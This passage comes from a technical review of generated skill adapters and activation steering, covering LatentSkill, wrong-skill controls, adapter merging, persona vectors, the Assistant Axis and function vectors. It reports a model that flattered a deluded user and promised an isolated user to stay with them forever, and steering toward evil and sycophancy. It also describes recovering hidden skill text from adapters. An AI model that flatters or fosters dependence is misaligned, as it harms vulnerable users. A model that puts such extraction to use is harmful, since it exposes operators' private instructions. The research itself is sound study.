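| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7 | 47.8 | 590 |
| SHINE | 59.3 | 61.2 | 530 |
| LatentSkill | 74.3 | 69.4 | 440 |

All five kinds of adapter learned from the same 237 o3 games, so those games can't explain LatentSkill's lead by themselves. But having so few games may explain why the ordinary adapters did so badly. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary adapter, which won over 90 percent of games with the same base model, learned from 41,686 single moves. A method like LatentSkill, which first processed 171,000 skill documents, has an advantage with so little game data.

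The prompt did better than LatentSkill on one type of task, cleaning an object and putting it away (74.2 against 64.5 percent in the unseen games). The size of LatentSkill's overall lead also depends on how well the prompt works. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, which gave the agent a list of permitted moves and its full history, the same Qwen3-8B won 75.9 percent of the games with a skill in the prompt. LatentSkill won a smaller share with its adapters, so its 21-point lead on the seen games is over a weak version of prompting.

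The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Search-QA, where the agent answers questions using a search tool, LatentSkill answered 35.6 percent exactly right, compared with 32.6 percent for putting the skill in the prompt and 34.4 percent for simply retrieving passages. With Llama3-8B as the base model, LatentSkill's advantage over the prompt was 15.7 points on the seen games, 7.4 on the unseen ones and 0.5 on Search-QA.

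The second training stage used only eight skills, five for ALFWorld and three for Search-QA, and these main tests used the same eight. The unseen games take place in rooms that are missing from the training games, but they need no new skill. Only one test shows what happens with unfamiliar skills, which a company would need to know before turning its own procedures into adapters. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LatentSkill scored 23.9 out of 100 without training on any shopping tasks. The model scored 10.3 without a skill and 6.7 with the skill in the prompt. This is encouraging, but the comparison didn't include an adapter generated from an unrelated skill, which might have helped just as much.

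### Loading the wrong skill

Li and Chen made that comparison on search questions. Their hypernetwork generates a shift in the activations after each layer:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + m\,W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

$\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The shift depends on $h$, so its effect varies with the text, as an adapter's does. Each skill's shift is defined by 2.36 million numbers, 9.25 times fewer than a LatentSkill adapter. The training resembled LatentSkill's, using about 170,000 skill documents first and then about 8,500 pairs of a skill and an expert's actions.

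They then gave the hypernetwork the wrong document. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on 1,500 questions that need a single fact:

| Source of the shift | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The right skill | 46.6% |
| A wrong skill from the same field | 46.3% |
| A wrong skill from another field | 47.9% |
| The average of nine skills' shifts | 47.1% |

With 1,500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the wrong skills were neither better nor worse. Li and Chen report the same pattern for LoRA adapters. The shift itself did matter. On a subset of 600 questions, the model scored 46.5 percent with the trained shift, 40.5 percent with no shift, and 37.3 and 40.2 percent with two random shifts of the same size.

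The shift mostly changed how the model worked. Without it, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 2,238 characters per step and answered 30.5 percent of questions immediately, without searching. With it, the model averaged 45 characters per step and began with a search 99.9 percent of the time. Li and Chen conclude that the shift loads a general habit (search first, then answer briefly) and that almost any skill document can trigger it.

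The training makes this plausible. We can write each generated adapter as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the skill, $G_\phi(s) = \Delta_0 + \delta_s$. Every example helps to train $\Delta_0$, while $\delta_s$ improves only from examples where the skill's document requires something that the others don't. If the expert searches first under every skill, the hypernetwork can learn that once and hardly has to use the document. *LatentSkill*'s measurements fit this explanation. The adapters for different skills within one benchmark had an average cosine similarity of 0.982, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

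*LatentSkill* includes a small test of a wrong skill, though its purpose was to study combinations of skills. In 31 games, the agent had to examine an object under a lamp. It won 16 without a skill, 21 with an adapter for this task and 19 with an adapter for picking things up and putting them down. (In the main test, it won 24 with the adapter for this task.) The wrong skill gave a good part of the benefit, but 31 games are too few to say how much.

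If generated adapters mainly load habits, they may suit personas better than procedures, but none of these experiments generated a persona adapter.

### Did the content have room to matter?

Replacing the right skill with a wrong one can lower the score only if the right skill's content was useful. On the single-fact questions, putting the skill's text in the prompt raised the score by only 1.9 points, from 37.0 to 38.9 percent. Even if the shift had carried all of the skill's content, losing it might have lowered the score by no more than that, which is too little to detect with 1,500 questions. The wrong-skill result therefore doesn't establish that hypernetworks fail to pass on content.

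On questions that require several facts, the text in the prompt added 7.5 points. Li and Chen didn't run the wrong-skill control on these questions, but they did test the averaged shift, which scored 30.2 percent, compared with 30.0 for the matching shifts. This is better evidence that the choice of skill doesn't matter, though it isn't decisive, because the average includes the right skill and skills for answering questions by search have a lot in common.

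The prompt figures match those in *LatentSkill* to the decimal, so Li and Chen probably took them from there. In their own runs, the model without a shift started higher, scoring 38.5 percent on single-fact questions and 25.2 percent on the others. Measured from that baseline, the total gain from the shift is 6.3 points, not the 9.8 they report. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one base model and one kind of task, and that skills with more factual content may behave differently.

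A better test would use skills with rules that nobody could guess. Suppose a skill for the household game tells the agent to type "inventory" after picking up the first object. Researchers could generate one adapter from this text and another from a copy that replaces only that word with "look". If the agent's moves changed with the word, the adapters must have carried the content of the text, because a general habit can't produce that difference. Researchers should also check that the model follows the rule when the rule is in the prompt, and add an unrelated skill as a third condition.

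Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) supply most of what this test needs in *From LoRA to Language*. They trained ordinary adapters on ALFWorld games with one arbitrary step added, such as typing "inventory" just before the winning move. With these adapters, Qwen2.5-7B followed two such rules in 87 and 85 percent of games, while the model alone never did, so a small weight set can hold an arbitrary rule. The remaining step is to generate such an adapter from text. The choice of rule matters, because the same model followed these two rules in only 3 and 19 percent of games when a skill in the prompt stated them, but the researchers later found two others that it followed from text more than half the time.

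They also wrote 323 tasks that each require several specific behaviours from one of 41 public skills. Qwen3-8B scored 55.5 percent without a skill and 77.0 percent with the right one in the prompt. This 21.5-point gap gives content eleven times as much room to affect the score as the single-fact questions did. Ordinary adapters trained on answers written with the skill reached 65.6 to 68.0 percent. Running generated adapters on these tasks, with right and wrong documents, would be a much stronger test of Li and Chen's conclusion than their own benchmark was.

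### Gradual control or a threshold

An operator can multiply a generated adapter by a strength $m$, and the two groups disagree about the effect. *LatentSkill* calls the control continuous and reports results for nine strengths on ALFWorld. On the seen games, the success rate rose from 43.6 percent at $m = 0$ to 74.3 percent at $m = 0.6$, then fell to 22.9 percent at $m = 1.2$. On the unseen games, it peaked at 70.9 percent at $m = 0.5$ and fell to 8.2 percent at $m = 1.2$.

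The peak on the seen games, 74.3 percent, matches the main results, which suggests that the researchers chose the strength using the same games they reported scores on. If so, the 69.4 percent on the unseen games is the fairer figure.

Li and Chen found something more like a switch. These are their results for single-fact questions:

| Strength | Correct answers | Characters per step |
|---|---|---|
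| 0 | 38.5% | 2,238 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 2,247 |
| 0.5 | 34.1% | 2,315 |
| 1 | 46.6% | 45 |
| 1.5 | 22.2% | 5,790 |

At half strength the model was as wordy as before and slightly less accurate. At 1.5 times the trained strength it broke down.

Both sets of results could be right. A model that always picks the most probable token, as Li and Chen's did, changes its output only when one token overtakes another, so its token scores can shift smoothly while its behaviour changes abruptly. If the agent starts to play each household game properly at a different strength, the average over 140 games will still rise gradually. *LatentSkill* offers some support for this, since the best strength differed between types of task. On the unseen heating tasks, the strength that worked best overall on the seen games scored 21.7 points lower than the best strength for those tasks.

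Li and Chen also tested no strengths between 0.5 and 1, so they can't say how sharp the change is. Finding out would require increasing one adapter's strength in small steps and recording the probability of the same move at each step. Operators can't assume that half the strength will give half the skill, and both experiments show that a strength somewhat above the best one can be worse than no adapter.

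### Combining generated adapters

A user with ten skills might want to load them all at once. Generated adapters are harder to add together than separately trained ones because they resemble each other so much. For $N$ adapters of equal length $\ell$ and average cosine similarity $c$, the length of the sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i\Big\| = \ell\,\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\,c}$$

Yang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.888 between SHINE adapters for different documents, compared with less than 0.03 for ordinary trained adapters. The sum of five SHINE adapters is therefore about 4.8 times as long as one of them, rather than the 2.2 times expected for unrelated adapters. Given what happened to LatentSkill at a strength of 1.2, we shouldn't expect a model to work properly with five SHINE adapters added together.

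Averaging avoids the excess but weakens the content. With each adapter again written as $\Delta_0 + \delta_i$, the average is

$$\Delta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i$$

Averaging keeps the shared part at full strength and shrinks each document's own part to $1/N$ of its strength. This would explain why Li and Chen's averaged shift worked so well, if only the habit mattered. Averaging won't work for ten documents with different facts.

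Yang and colleagues' Latent Merger combines the documents at an earlier point. It averages the hypernetwork's internal vectors for them, adds a learned correction and generates one adapter from the result. The table shows the scores on SQuAD questions when one adapter had to serve for several passages:

| Method | 1 passage | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, sum | 66.8 | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
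| Doc-to-LoRA, average at the original rank | 66.8 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, Latent Merger | 66.8 | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| SHINE, sum | 56.8 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SHINE, average at the original rank | 56.8 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| SHINE, Latent Merger | 56.8 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Latent Merger, the best of these methods, still lost about half of SHINE's score and more than two thirds of Doc-to-LoRA's with ten passages. These tests used facts, not skills. On other questions that require combining two documents, Latent Merger was no better than a plain average until the researchers trained it on such questions.

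To combine skills, Zhao and colleagues found it best to join their texts and generate a single adapter from the result. On SkillEval tasks that need two or three skills, this scored 50.9, compared with 47.0 for placing separately generated adapters side by side and 44.3 for averaging them. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the lead over side-by-side adapters may be luck.

*LatentSkill* tested ways to add the skill for picking up objects to the one for examining them under a lamp, using the same 31 games each time. The agent won 21 games with the lamp skill alone, 19 with the two skill texts joined, and 20 with the sum of the two adapters. It won 25 when both skills were split into parts, with an adapter generated for each part and shared parts included only once. This fits the formula for the sum, in which the shared parts add up to too much. But someone has to divide the skills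 by meaning first, and the gain over the lamp skill alone was four games.

### Recovering the text from an adapter

*LatentSkill* presents keeping the skill's text out of the prompt as an advantage, since a user might trick the model into revealing text placed there. Swadha and colleagues show that the adapter can still reveal much of it. They attached LatentSkill adapters to Qwen3-8B, added a small second adapter that they had trained to write skill documents, and asked the model for the document. For skills absent from the second adapter's training data, the output contained 39 to 44 percent of the original's key instructions, as judged by another model. When the LatentSkill adapter was for a different skill, the output contained 1.3 to 1.5 percent.

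This complicates Li and Chen's account. LatentSkill adapters are very similar to one another (Swadha and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.88), but the small part that differs holds a good deal of the source document's content. Much of that content survived the second training stage, since the lower figure, 39 percent, comes from adapters generated by a hypernetwork that had completed that stage. An adapter can evidently contain a document's content without that content having much effect on how the model does a task.

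Recovering the documents required running the adapter. When the researchers treated its weights as data and trained a network to turn them into text, the output carried about one bit of information per document. A simpler analysis of the weights correctly identified which skill an adapter held for all 37 test skills, but identifying a skill reveals much less than listing its instructions. Even in the documents recovered by running the adapter, the original didn't support 39 percent of the statements, so anyone who uses this method to inspect a stranger's adapter has to expect invented rules among the real ones.

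Adapters trained only on behaviour, not on reproducing the document, revealed just 1 to 2 percent of the instructions. For these adapters, Swadha and colleagues had a Claude model play games with and without the adapter, then write a skill from what it observed. Without a reward signal, Claude's skills recovered 58 percent of an ALFWorld adapter's benefit. They still recovered 48 percent when the researchers gave Claude an adapter for the wrong task, so most of the skill probably came from what Claude already knew about tidying a house.

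## Steering with activation vectors

Li and Chen's hypernetwork turns a skill document into a shift in the activations, and that shift varies with the text the model is processing. A steering vector is much simpler. It is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the residual stream while the model runs, and its basic form requires no training. Anthropic gave an early public demonstration in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot in which it had strengthened an internal feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject.

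### From contrasting answers to a vector

To make a pirate vector, researchers put the same questions to a model twice, once with a system prompt that asks for a pirate and once with a prompt that asks for ordinary speech. At one layer, they record the residual stream for every token of the answers. They average these activations over all the pirate answers ($\bar h^{+}$) and over all the ordinary ones ($\bar h^{-}$), then subtract:

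$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \lambda v$$

The second formula describes the intervention. When the model answers a new question, the software replaces $h$ with $h'$ at that layer, usually at every token. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose activations had only two entries. The ordinary answers to a question about France average (1, 4), and those about baking average (3, 0). The pirate answers average (4, 5) for France and (6, 1) for baking. The overall averages are (2, 2) for ordinary speech and (5, 3) for pirate speech, so $v$ = (3, 1). The two topics produce very different activations, but each counts equally in both averages, so the subtraction cancels their effect. If a new question produces the activation (0, 2), steering with $\lambda = 1$ changes it to (3, 3).

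In a real model the difference varies from question to question, so researchers average over many. In Persona Vectors, a widely used recipe from 2025, a stronger language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions, 20 for making the vector and 20 for testing it (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *PERSONA*). Heyman and Vandeputte sampled ten answers for each combination of prompt and question, which gives 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 answers with the trait and 1,000 without. Researchers then use another model's ratings to filter out answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.

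If each answer has 200 tokens and a GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second across a batch, generating all 2,000 answers takes a little over three minutes. Preparing a vector therefore takes longer than writing a one-sentence prompt but less time than most training runs.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Most researchers steer at a middle layer. By then the activations represent what the text is about, and enough layers remain for the added vector to affect the answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds its vector at layer 40 and explains that this leaves half of the network to act on it.

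*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering at two depths in each of two Gemma 2 models. Difference-of-averages vectors scored higher at the earlier layer in both: 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20 in the smaller model, and 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31 in the larger one. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much a trait prompt contributes at each layer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier research had picked for steering was the last one with a large contribution, or the one right after it. This pattern may help predict the best layer.

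The value of $\lambda$ means little by itself, because the length of the residual stream differs between layers and models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore rescale the vector:

$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer, so setting $c = 0.1$ adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation.

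Traits respond very differently to the same strength. Feng and colleagues had a language model rate answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed a trait:

| Trait | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already about as dependable as this scale can measure. The researchers attribute the weak effect on self-interest to safety training. A vector's effect can also vary by input. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a vector worked on some inputs but had a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others.

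When $\lambda$ is too large, the answers stop making sense, and the two-dimensional example suggests one reason. Each part of a layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so the stream's direction matters more than its length. Without steering, the activations for France, (1, 4), and baking, (3, 0), point 76 degrees apart. With $\lambda = 1$ they become (4, 5) and (6, 1), which are 42 degrees apart. With $\lambda = 10$ they become (31, 14) and (33, 10), which are only 7 degrees apart. Both now point nearly along $v$, so the later layers get little information about which question the user asked.

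Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction for every method they tested. In the earlier layers, steering too strongly also made the target concept less prominent.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for hundreds of characters from three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to find where the default assistant persona lies among them. A vector for one trait doesn't show how that trait relates to a model's other traits and characters.

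Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under each prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 per model. Another language model judged whether each response fully played the role, played it while still claiming to be an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, Lu and colleagues separated the full and partial performances, dropped any group with fewer than ten responses, and averaged the middle-layer activations of each remaining group into a role vector. Each model ended up with 377 to 463 role vectors.

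They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 components explained 70 percent of the variation between roles. The same components explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation between activations in ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably comes from the answers' topics and sentence structure.

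The main component has characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. If we scale each component so that the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant is only 0.03 from one end of the main component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The main component therefore seems to measure how close a character is to the default assistant.

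This ordering is largely the same across models. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role vector aligned with the main component in each model, and the results correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the third component, the correlation was only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to theirs.

This is good evidence that the three models sort the same characters in the same way. It is less certain that the number of components, or which one comes first, would hold for other lists of characters. The main component of a list of 275 office jobs, for example, might measure something else. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

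The interventions used a simpler direction called the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of all the fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the main component was above 0.71 in every model.

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 professional roles that the models normally play while still calling themselves an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named Alibaba's laboratory. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced disjointed remarks about making sense of the world and finding freedom. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose when strongly steered. Lu and colleagues also used this direction to track persona drift in long conversations.

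### Activation capping

Adding a fixed amount of the axis to every token would push the model even when it is already behaving like the assistant. Lu and colleagues instead apply a push only when an activation falls too low on the axis:

$$h' = h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ extends along it, and $\tau$ is the threshold. If $v$ = (1, 0) and $\tau = 3$, the activation (4, 5) is already above the threshold and stays the same. For (2, 5), the minimum is −1, so the activation becomes (3, 5). The second entry, which might carry the topic, doesn't change. The researchers call the method activation capping, although $\tau$ is a floor.

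They set $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of the values recorded for the default assistant and the roles together, which was close to the assistant's average. Some activations in ordinary answers must fall below that average, so capping changes them too. Capping only one layer did not have a useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60 percent. Performance did not fall overall on four benchmarks, which tested following checkable instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. A few settings slightly improved some scores. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the tradeoff between safety and performance may be worse on new requests. The harm test used only prompts that assign a persona likely to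 comply with harmful requests, so the 60 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

For those, the evidence is a few case studies. In one, a user became convinced they were developing a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen answered, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged its claims and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, a user was withdrawing from other people. Qwen promised to be with them forever, but with capping it offered support and suggested they also talk to others. A replay can't show how the user would have reacted to the new answers, since the user's messages stay the same.

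Capping could also interfere with a persona that an operator wants. In Qwen, the pirate is among the five roles least similar to the default assistant, so pirate speech would probably fall below the threshold. The operator would then have to lower $\tau$ or turn capping off.

### Steering compared with prompting

A prompt is easier to write than a vector is to extract, so a vector needs some advantage to be worth using. Wu and colleagues compared the two on 500 concepts, with the Golden Gate Bridge as their example. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters had to work a concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

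$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer that praises the bridge at length and ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.615 |
| Best trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The vectors did worse even though the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best. Yet the difference-of-averages vectors were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. The direction evidently represents the concept, but adding it at every token is a poor way to make a model write about it.

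The training examples may have made these vectors worse. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the ones that didn't, so the difference between the two sets' averages could partly reflect the models' different styles.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, and Anthropic took its Golden Gate Bridge feature from one. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes the low score for this method and reports that such features come close to the LoRA score if researchers use labelled examples to select and name them. Part of the original gap may therefore come from picking the wrong features.

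Heyman and Vandeputte asked what a prompt does to the activations that a constant vector doesn't. Let $x$ be a question, $x'$ the same question with an instruction to flatter the user, and $y$ an answer the model wrote to $x'$. They ran the model on $y$ twice, once after each version of the question, and subtracted the activations at every token $i$:

$$\Delta_i = h_i(x', y) - h_i(x, y)$$

The length of $\Delta_i$ varies from token to token, so a constant vector can't match it. The flattery prompt had its strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery.

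Their replacement keeps a single direction $z$ at each layer but calculates the strength from the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

Training sets $w$, $b$ and $z$, and an operator can change $\alpha$ to adjust the overall strength. If $w\cdot h + b$ is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the formula adds $2\alpha z$ to the first token's activation and nothing to the second's. In the most successful version, training minimizes the difference between the activations the formula produces and those the prompt produces.

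They tested the method on three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up). A stronger push usually gives more of the trait and less coherence, so the table compares each method at the strength where its answers were as coherent as prompted ones. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
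| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-dependent strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token added 9 to 25 points over constant vectors when the method acted on one layer. When it acted on all layers, it helped slightly in two models and did worse than constant vectors in the third. Steering every layer instead of one gave the largest gains, adding 35 to 41 points to the scores of the trained constant vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte found that later layers partly redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the tokens that a prompt would have affected, which may explain why constant vectors can still do well.

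The improved method is less simple than a plain vector. It needs a training run and a prompt that already works, which supplies the training answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, $w$, $b$ and $z$ for all 32 layers total about 262,000 numbers, compared with 4,096 for one vector and about 21 million for a rank-8 adapter on every layer.

On part of AxBench, the all-layer version also beat prompting, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.120 against 1.075 for the larger one. It was trained on 72 examples per concept, written by a stronger model, whereas the prompted model had no such examples. The smaller model's steered answers were also noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

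Prompts still outperform steering on instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 percent of these instructions when they were in the prompt and 71.9 percent with the best steering method. With a trained constant vector in one layer, it followed 13.4 percent, barely more than the 11.4 percent it followed with no instruction. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, and a vector for "several sections" can't specify that number.

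An operator can combine prompting with steering. Gemma-2-9B followed 93.1 percent of the instructions, with almost no loss of coherence, when the instruction was in its prompt and token-dependent steering was applied to one layer. The combination also raised instruction-following in three smaller models by 16 to 24 points over the prompt alone, but lowered their coherence by 2 to 6 points.

These comparisons cover single answers, as do nearly all tests of steering, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Such tests don't show whether a small loss of coherence in each reply builds up over a long conversation.

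### Adding and subtracting traits

If a trait is a direction, we should be able to build a character by adding directions together. Feng and colleagues tested this with the Big Five, a set of personality dimensions from psychology. They extracted a vector for each end of each dimension, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. To measure the results, they turned a standard 44-item questionnaire into short scenarios and had a language model rate the answers.

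Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. For most vectors, the score rose almost linearly with $\lambda$, with correlations above 0.9.

Feng and colleagues describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal (at right angles), but some clearly are not. The nervous and careless vectors, for example, have a positive cosine similarity. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $s$, adding $\lambda$ times the first also adds $\lambda s$ along the second. With a hypothetical $s$ of 0.3, adding 2 times the nervous vector would also add 0.6 along the careless one. An operator can remove this overlap by first subtracting $s$ times the careless vector from the nervous one. But if anxious people in the training data make more mistakes,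 the model may then portray an anxious person less convincingly.

On PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions about everyday situations per trait, steered Llama-3-8B averaged 9.60. A rank-8 LoRA adapter scored 9.61, a prompt with a single adjective 8.39, and a prompt with a trait description written by a model 9.43. Steering and the adapter differed more on individual traits, with steering scoring higher on neuroticism (9.79 against 9.42) and lower on extraversion (9.45 against 9.86). Four of the seven methods scored above 9.4, so the benchmark may be too easy to separate them. Someone who can only send text to a model would get nearly the same result with the trait description prompt as with steering.

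Vectors are easier to change from one message to the next. Feng and colleagues first have the model read the conversation and predict how much of each trait the next reply needs, on a scale from −2 to 2. The software multiplies each trait's vector by its predicted value and adds up the results, and the model then writes the reply. In one scenario, a food truck owner with a growing queue receives an invitation to join a local association. The unsteered reply is composed and polite, while the steered one starts with "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about the generator.

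A language model judge preferred the steered replies in 73 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the model, but the main comparison was with unsteered replies rather than with replies to a prompt that describes the predicted traits. On the depth and relevance of the information, steered replies won 48 to 61 percent of the time, with two of the six models below 50 percent. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test hardly changed, but this isn't evidence that steering is harmless, because the model predicted multipliers near zero on those questions and the software applied almost no steering.

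### Vectors from earlier in training

Developers update their models often, so it matters whether a vector still works after further training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published intermediate versions from throughout its pre-training. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 of these versions. A partly trained base model doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text.

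The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pre-training. Before that, the model's text was too incoherent to extract vectors from. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, although later vectors generally had a larger effect. The traits developed at different speeds. The evil vector reached its full effect on the model it came from after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous vector was still weak at the end of pre-training.

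The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones. This is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. The early vectors therefore contained part of the final direction, along with a lot that later training discarded.

Post-training changed how strongly the model responded to the vectors. The effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors dropped mainly during training on people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers. Lu and colleagues found that a vector from a chat model can also steer a base model. When they steered two base models toward the assistant, sentences starting with "My job is to" mentioned helping professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious callings less often.

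A vector may stop working after further training. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the experiment on Apertus-8B, most early vectors still worked on the chat model, but evil vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect. An operator who updates a model can try the old vector first, but should test it and adjust its strength. Extracting a new one takes only minutes.

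### Function vectors

A vector can also make a model perform a task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from prompts that contain examples, such as a list of words with their opposites. They focused on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
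2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They picked the heads with the largest effect across many tasks, which were 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector.

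The researchers added the vector about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of a prompt with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation, rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent for Llama 2 70B. The tests included only questions that the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt, so these figures measure how much of that performance the vector can reproduce without examples. Results varied by task. With the vector, GPT-J's accuracy was 83 percent on capital cities but 20 percent on past tenses.

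The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J wrote about tulips and windmills, but with the vector for capitals it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

Function vectors have failed in other settings. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested 14 simple tasks and found that effective vectors tend to come only from particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. It also reports no success with function vectors in Gemma 3 models. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar vector, the task vector, which comes from the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of from selected attention heads.

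Todd and colleagues also tried to combine two operations. To get the capital of the last country in a list, they calculated

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

One combined vector is meant to make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, such as Paris for "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". GPT-J was right 60 percent of the time with this vector, compared with 32 percent with ten examples in the prompt. With a vector built in the same way for translating the last word into French, it was right 6 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent with examples. The combined vectors beat the examples on three of eight such tasks.

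Even the successful cases are much simpler than a skill like Dennis and colleagues' 14-step travel booking, where the agent has to keep track of its current step, choose the next one from the customer's answer, and follow details such as a refund deadline. A function vector triggers one operation and cannot track progress. A program could switch vectors at each step, but then the program would contain the procedure and the vectors would only carry out its parts.

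### Access and removal

Steering requires access to a model's activations while the model runs, so customers of a commercial service can use steering only if the provider offers it.

An operator can remove a steering vector between one token and the next without having to restore any weights. But if the vector steered earlier tokens, their cached keys and values in layers after the one where it was added still reflect its effect until the server reprocesses the conversation, as it does after an adapter swap.

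Replies the model wrote under steering stay in the context after the steering stops, just as replies written under a persona prompt stay after someone deletes the prompt. An operator who wants to return the model fully to its default behavior has to delete or rewrite those replies too.

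## How long a prompted persona lasts

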